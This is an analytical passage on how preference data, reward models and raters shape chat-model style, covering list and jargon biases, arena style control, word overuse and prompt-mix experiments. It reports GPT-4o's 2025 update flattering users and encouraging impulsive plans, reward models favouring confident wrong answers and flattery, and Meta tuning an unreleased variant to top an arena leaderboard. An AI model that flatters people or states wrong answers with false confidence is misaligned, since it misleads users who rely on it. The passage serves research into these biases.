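With lists, however, the reward models chose the list in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. This suggests that people generally like lists, at least in answers to the single-sentence Chatbot Arena questions used in the test. People may like a list of the health benefits of exercise and still dislike one in reply to news of a friend's illness. The same rewriting method would work on personal messages, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include any.

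To trace the biases back to training data, the team examined 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model can learn such imbalances, but their size does not predict how far it will depart from people's judgments. Lists had the larger imbalance but the least disagreement between the model and people, while jargon had a much smaller imbalance and disagreement in more than half of the pairs.

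The list figure is ambiguous in the same way as the 66 percent in the invented example. GPT-4o labeled whether each Skywork query asked for a list, but the published counts combine all queries. Counting only the queries that did not ask for a list would provide a partial check by showing whether raters chose lists there too.

The team then tried to repair the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

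| Feature | Change in disagreement, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. For lists, the repair moved the reward models away from a preference that people shared. A correction that penalizes lists everywhere can therefore make the model worse on questions where a list is useful.

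### How an arena corrects for style

Arena voters may also choose a longer or more heavily formatted answer for its appearance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control. It treats chat models as the players in the Bradley-Terry model and adds terms for differences in style:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s\gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two ratings, $z_s$ is the difference between the answers in style feature $s$, and $\gamma_s$ measures how much that feature sways votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference in length gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, if they have 40 and 20.

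The regression can separate style from the ratings because the same two models produce different gaps in length from one vote to the next. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If rescaling makes one unit a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer from an equally good model wins

$$\sigma(0.249)\approx56\%$$

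of votes. A model that wins 56 percent of its votes with answers that much longer would get no credit for substance. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

The correction changed several ranks considerably:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
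| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS notes that these results are observational. A model that works through a problem step by step may write an answer that is both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of that quality to style. Other sites make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time.

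A single coefficient for length also averages over the site's prompts. If the true coefficient were 0.5 for three quarters of the votes and −0.5 for the rest, the regression would give about 0.25, nearly the published value. Fitting separate coefficients for coding and creative writing would show whether voters prefer different styles for the two kinds of prompt.

### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and reported an arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the model on the arena was not the one Meta had released. In fine print, Meta described the arena model as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants.

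LMArena replied that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. According to the statement reproduced by Willison, the site released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the variant, added the public version of Maverick and changed its rules. The Verge reports that Meta had not explicitly broken the earlier rules.

The journalist who reviewed the released comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was surprised that voters consistently chose answers that were too long and often wrong, though this was one person's impression and no count was given. The Decoder reports that the variant fell from second to fifth place under style control. The public version placed 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

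Ranks are a coarse measure, but these suggest that length and markdown explain only part of the gap between the two versions. Tone could explain some of the rest, because style control did not cover it at the time. LMArena noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended style control to emoji count and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is also observational, so it can't rule out that positive answers are also better ones.

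Visitors to the same site judged both versions of Maverick, so differences in prompts or voters are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Meta evidently found a style that those visitors liked. It has not disclosed which prompts it used to tune the variant, so it is unclear whether the style came from the prompt mix, the choice of answers or a reward model built from votes.

### Confidence and agreement

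Reward models can also favor a confident tone. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained the phrase. Wrong answers ought to score higher when they admit doubt, so this bias goes beyond a reasonable preference for directness.

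Correcting one habit in a model can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The penalty per token was the same for every prompt, whether a user wanted the name of a capital city or a careful explanation of a diagnosis.

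Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three proprietary models used as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Every query in the test expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, so the results do not show whether a preference for flattery learned on such prompts spreads to plain requests for facts.

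### A test that changes only the prompts

No published experiment seems to have kept the raters fixed, changed only the prompt mix and measured the style of the resulting models. Ivison and colleagues changed the prompts while keeping a reward model fixed, but they tested skills such as mathematics and coding. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the answers but not the kinds of prompt. That prompt mix affects style is therefore still a conjecture.

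A direct test would start by asking raters whether they prefer a list or a prose version of the same reply, for both technical questions and personal messages. The researchers would then choose a judge that matches those preferences on both kinds of prompt and use it to tune two copies of one model. One copy would train on nine technical questions for every personal message, and the other on equal numbers of each. Both would train on the same total number of prompts for the same number of steps.

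The outcome is how often each copy answers new personal messages with a list. With 200 such messages per copy, a difference of 15 percentage points would be about three times its standard error. If people prefer prose in these replies but the copy trained on mostly technical prompts writes more lists, the prompt mix has caused the misplaced lists. If people prefer lists even in these replies, both copies would probably learn to write them, and changing the mix would do little to reduce them.

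## Separating the effect of prompts from pretraining and raters

Suppose testers find that a chat model writes worse condolence letters in Swahili than in English. The prompt pool may be the cause if it held few Swahili requests, but five other parts of training could produce the same gap:

| Possible cause | How it could make the Swahili letters worse | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model saw little Swahili | Measure the gap in the base model |
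| Example answers | The Swahili letters in fine-tuning were clumsy translations | Replace them with letters by good Swahili writers |
| Raters | They read Swahili poorly and picked the longer letter | Have fluent speakers judge the same pairs |
| Feedback signal | The developer rewarded replies that users answered, and a finished letter needs no answer | Train on direct comparisons of the same letters |
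| Written policy | The rules told raters to prefer informal letters, which suits English better | Change the rule and judge the same pairs again |
| Prompt mix | The pool had few requests for Swahili letters | Change the prompts and nothing else |

Several of these causes could act together. Comparing a base model with its tuned version, as Ryan and colleagues did for several languages, separates what the model could already do from what tuning added. It can't separate the effects of the new prompts, answers, judgments and rules, because tuning introduces them all together.

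### Changing only the prompts

A cleaner experiment is to tune copies of one model on different prompts and keep everything else the same. If the starting models differed, those differences would carry through to the results, and with different raters, a higher score could come from better feedback. The number of prompts, the number and length of preference pairs, and the number of training steps also need to match. Matching only the number of prompts isn't enough if one pool consists of long conversations.

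The answers can't be identical, because they respond to different prompts. The nearest substitute is to have the same models write them with the same settings.

The experimenter should then test both copies on prompts like those each was trained on. If each copy does better than the other on its own kind of prompt, the training prompts have made the copies specialize. If one copy does better on both kinds, its training prompts were probably better in general, perhaps because they were clearer or harder, and the result would be little evidence of harm from skew.

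He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *AIR* to study how developers build preference data. They separately varied how answers were scored, how prompts were chosen and how answers were paired. Every run trained *Tulu 3*'s fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 pairs, with one pass of direct preference optimization.

When only the instructions to the language model that scored the answers changed, and the prompts and number of pairs stayed the same, the average benchmark score ranged from 40.3 to 43.5. The starting model scored 34.0, so the choice of instructions accounted for about a third of the largest gain.

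To vary the prompts, He and colleagues selected them by how much the scores of five models' answers differed. Prompts whose answers had similar scores worked better than those with widely spread scores, by 3.7 points on one chat test and 4.6 on another. This shows that the choice of prompts can matter when the judge is fixed. But the experiment did not deliberately vary languages or topics, so it does not test skew.

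### One judge for two prompt pools

Sun and colleagues came closer by comparing real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with synthetic prompts generated by a program. They used a single large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the judge in both training and testing.

The team first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 100,000 LMSYS prompts with answers from a stronger model. This model then wrote several answers to each prompt in the two pools. The judge scored the answers, and for each prompt the team paired the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the others. The team then tuned copies of the model on these pairs, apparently by direct preference optimization, with three runs for each pool.

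The table gives the judge's average scores for the tuned models' answers and how often the judge preferred them to the starting model's. AlpacaEval is a public set of 805 test prompts that come from neither pool. The margins are 95 percent intervals over the three runs.

| Test prompts | Starting score | Score, LMSYS pool | Score, synthetic pool | Wins, LMSYS pool | Wins, synthetic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
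| LMSYS, validation | 5.245 | 5.498 ± 0.005 | 5.465 ± 0.006 | 71.9% ± 2.0 | 69.6% ± 0.8 |
| LMSYS, test | 5.284 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 67.3% ± 1.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 5.383 | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 5.635 ± 0.015 | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

LMSYS prompts gave better results on other LMSYS prompts, as Sun and colleagues expected, but in their appendix the synthetic prompts did better on AlpacaEval. Some of these differences are uncertain, because the intervals overlap for the average score on the LMSYS test prompts and for the win rate on AlpacaEval, though not for the other measure on either test. Still, the better pool seems to have depended on the test, so a developer who tested only on LMSYS prompts would have chosen a pool that did slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

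The differences are also small. On the LMSYS test prompts, tuning on the synthetic pool raised the average score by 0.203, or 93 percent of the gain from the LMSYS pool. On AlpacaEval, the LMSYS pool produced 86 percent of the gain from the synthetic pool. Most of what the model learned from either pool carried over to other kinds of prompts.

In the same study, the source of the reward mattered much more than the prompt pool. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the judge's choices, one method's average score fell by 0.305 on the LMSYS test prompts and by 0.213 on AlpacaEval. These drops are about 19 and 6 times the differences between the two prompt pools. The two effects are only roughly comparable, because the model kept writing new answers during training in the reward runs, while the prompt comparison apparently used fixed pairs.

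Several features of the setup could have affected the size of the prompt effect:

- The starting model had already been through fine-tuning on LMSYS prompts. Leaving them out of the preference pairs therefore removed them from only one stage, which probably made the difference on LMSYS tests smaller.
- The team chose training settings and saved versions of the models by their scores on LMSYS validation prompts. This could have given the LMSYS pool a small advantage.
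- Sun and colleagues don't give the size of the synthetic pool, so the amount of data may have differed.
- They also don't compare the pools' languages or topics. The result can't show which difference between the prompts mattered.

Because the experiment treats the fixed judge's scores as correct, it also can't reveal harm from raters or reward models that are less accurate on rare prompts. These errors may be one of the main ways an uneven prompt mix causes problems in ordinary preference training.

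The team also tested the models on MT-Bench, with a different language model grading the answers. Those scores fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell which pool was better. Models trained on two prompt pools could therefore get similar MT-Bench scores even if the prompts had different effects.

### LMSYS conversations and Vicuna

In an earlier comparison, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and used MT-Bench to compare the resulting models with Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations. The "HighQuality" set contained answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while "Upvote" contained answers from open models, selected by user votes.

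| Model | Conversations | Training tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before tuning | None | None | 3.95 | 42.4 |
| Upvote-7B | 39,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 19 million | 5.86 | 45.0 |
| HighQuality-7B | 45,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 33 million | 6.03 | 47.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT | 370 million | 6.17 | 49.8 |

Zheng and colleagues took the small gap between HighQuality-7B and Vicuna as a sign that the two sources have prompts of similar quality. That may be right, but Vicuna trained on 11 times as many tokens, so the LMSYS prompts could have been better and Vicuna's extra data could have made up for it. The LMSYS prompts could also have been worse but paired with better answers that offset the difference.

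Upvote-7B scored lower than HighQuality-7B, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to weaker answers from the open models. But the two training sets contained different conversations, so the prompts differed as well as the answers. Upvote also had 42 percent fewer tokens, and its conversations averaged about 490 tokens, compared with about 730 in HighQuality. Answer quality is a likely cause of the lower score, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of the prompts and the amount of data.

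Zheng and colleagues warn that the LMSYS conversations may also include some MT-Bench and MMLU questions, which could have raised the scores of the two models trained on those conversations. The comparison also doesn't show how the prompts would affect preference tuning, because all three chat models learned by supervised fine-tuning.

As with Singh and colleagues' experiment on arena data, the comparison would test the prompts much more directly if one model wrote all the answers. The two sets would also need the same number of tokens.

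### Dividing up a gap

With a controlled comparison, a developer can estimate how much of an observed gap comes from the prompt mix. Suppose a model scores 12 points lower in Swahili than in English before preference tuning. The developer tunes one copy on English prompts alone and another on a balanced mix of the two languages. The gap is 18 points in the first copy and 13 in the second (all figures invented). The 18 points then divide as follows:

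$$18=\underbrace{12}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{(18-13)}_{\text{prompt mix}}+\underbrace{(13-12)}_{\text{rest of preference tuning}}$$

Two thirds of the gap existed before preference tuning. The English-only mix added 5 points and the rest of preference tuning added 1.

The inherited part of the gap includes any effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and the fine-tuning prompts may have been skewed too. Measuring the gap in the base model would help separate the two stages, though low scores there can hide it, as they did in the dialect tests.

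The size of the prompt effect also depends on the developer's comparison mix. If a third copy, tuned mostly on Swahili prompts, had a gap of 8 points, then 10 points would be due to using English-only prompts instead of that mix. The remainder would be −4 points because preference tuning on the mostly Swahili mix narrowed the inherited gap. Both divisions are valid, so measuring "the effect of skew" requires first deciding what the mix should have been.

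Test scores also have errors. If each language's score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each gap and 2 points for a difference between two gaps. The 5 points attributed to the prompt mix would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is reasonably good evidence of an effect. The 1 point attributed to the rest of tuning could easily be chance.

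### When causes depend on each other

The division gives a fixed number of points to each cause, but one cause can change the effect of another. Suppose the raters in the example were fluent in Swahili. If they had barely read the language instead, they would have chosen between Swahili letters almost at random, so adding Swahili prompts would have helped much less.

To measure this, the developer can train four copies of the model, one for each combination of prompt mix and rater group. The table shows invented gaps between English and Swahili:

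| | English-only prompts | Balanced prompts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with little Swahili | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Raters fluent in both languages | 18 | 13 | 5 |

With English-only prompts, it makes no difference here which group judges the answers. Changing only the prompts, while keeping the raters with little Swahili, narrows the gap by 1 point. Changing both narrows it by 5. The interaction is the difference between the two reductions:

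$$(18-13)-(18-17)=4$$

These 4 points come from the interaction between the two changes. If the developer hires fluent raters first and then balances the prompts, the prompts seem to account for all 5 points. If the developer balances the prompts first, they seem to account for 1 point and the raters for 4. Without the interaction, the order would not matter.

Some published breakdowns don't settle this question. He and colleagues added their improvements one after another, gaining 1.78 points from scoring, 1.07 from prompt selection and 2.46 from better pairs of answers. They take the total of 5.31 as confirmation that each part contributes independently, but gains measured this way always add up to the total, even if the parts interact. A different order might have given each improvement a different share.

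In the four-copy design, both groups must judge answers to both sets of prompts. Both groups should see the same candidate answers, and nobody should judge answers to a prompt they wrote. The developer should also train each combination more than once.

Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences. In the example, each gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an interaction that combines four gaps has a standard error of about 2.8. An interaction of 4 points would not be clearly distinguishable from noise. Using four times as many test prompts would roughly halve the standard error, as long as most of the error comes from the sample of test prompts rather than from variation between training runs.

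### When the same person writes and judges

Many preference datasets, including PRISM and those collected from arena visitors, cannot be used to fill this table because people judged answers only to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the resulting problem as confounding, in which a hidden factor, here something about the person, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

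For example, doctors are more likely than patients to ask about rare conditions, and may also prefer more technical detail. A reward model trained on doctors' comparisons could learn to favor technical detail for any question about a rare condition. A patient asking about one would then get an answer suited to a doctor. Collecting more of these questions from doctors would improve coverage of the topic, but it would not show what patients prefer.

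Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters judged ordinary requests by helpfulness and provocative ones by harmlessness. Other researchers had already created artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how someone concerned only with harmlessness would judge answers to an ordinary request. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often each type of prompt was paired with its usual standard, while specifying which standard the reward model should apply.

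Reward models trained only on matched cases did well on new matched cases. On mismatched cases, their accuracy was just under 55 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases. This is probably the nearest existing experiment to the four-copy design, though it used artificial judgments and tested only reward models, not chat models tuned with them.

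Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried two reward models designed to keep features of the text separate from the standard of judgment. These did better than an ordinary reward model when the data contained some mismatched cases, but when the data contained none, they failed on such cases too.

A developer can collect some of those comparisons by sending a random sample of prompts to people who didn't write them. Patients would then judge some answers to doctors' questions, and vice versa. The new raters may misunderstand what the writer wanted, so it would help to compare their judgments with the writer's own on the same answers.

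Features of the answers can also be correlated with the type of prompt. If every work-related prompt in a pool leads to formal answers and every casual prompt to informal ones, the data provide no direct evidence for a reward model to learn whether people would like an informal answer to a question about work.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such links using two other features, truthfulness and instruction following. They trained reward models on data in which the two features were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on cases where a higher score on one tended to come with a lower score on the other. Accuracy fell from 64.5 percent with no correlation in training to 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. More varied candidate answers would help even if the prompts stayed the same.

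### Overused words

Raters may explain more of chat models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate" than the prompt mix does. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and chat versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The chat version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. Of the 814 words the chat version used significantly more than the base model did, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the abstracts' real endings.

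This suggests that the habit came mostly from tuning, but it doesn't show which stage of tuning was responsible. To test the role of raters, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts matched for content and length. In each pair, one version contained many of the favored words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workers that technology companies often hire as raters. After careless responses were removed, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 judgments favored the version with more of the words.

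The prompt mix is not needed to explain such a preference, because the two versions had the same subject and differed mainly in wording. If raters prefer these words on most subjects, a more balanced set of prompts would teach the model the same habit.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than the main test suggests, because that test treats all judgments as independent, though each participant could contribute up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, and it gives the same estimate. The published test statistic for this model compares the rate with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50 percent. The standard error calculated from that statistic is about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent, so the difference could be due to chance.

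The preference also seems too small to explain the whole increase. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4 percent win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would raise the probability of the favored version relative to the other by a factor of about 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The larger increase could come from a weaker penalty, a reward model that exaggerated the preference, or something outside the comparisons.

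The word "nuanced" fits the explanation poorly. It had the largest relative increase of any word, though it appeared only once or twice in the base model's text. Yet in pairs where the version with more favored words contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. If so, raters in 2025 may have reacted differently from those whose judgments were used to train Llama.

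The overuse could also come from example answers. The chat model went through supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates another chat model's answers can pick up that model's vocabulary without any preference comparisons. Juzek and Ward say that no stage other than preference training is known to contribute, but they did not test the stages separately. Someone could do so with an open model by counting the overused words after each stage.

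### GPT-4o's flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Testing one change at a time can miss this kind of interaction.

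A change in how rewards are combined can reverse a model's behavior on the same prompt. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 2 points lower on users' ratings. With 80 percent of the weight on the main reward, the honest answer leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$ points. With 60 percent, it trails by 0.2. At that weighting, adding more prompts of the same kind would only train the model more thoroughly to flatter.

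The feedback signal fits this episode better than the prompt mix because OpenAI had just added a reward that can favor agreeable answers. Users also rate replies to their own messages, so the model may have just flattered the person giving the thumbs-up. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people judging answers to someone else's opinion chose the more flattering answer only about half the time.

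OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward. The update also included fresher data, which may have changed the prompts. The ratings could also have changed the mix of prompts, because they come only from conversations that users choose to rate. If people rate personal conversations more often than requests for code, a reward based on ratings will give personal conversations more weight.

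OpenAI wrote that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had also become much more common than a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in such conversations, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Its general tests looked good, and most signals from users in a small trial were positive, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating the update with the same prompts and removing only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If the flattery disappeared, the new reward was necessary for it, though perhaps only in combination with the other changes. If the flattery remained, OpenAI could then restore the older data to see whether the prompts had contributed.
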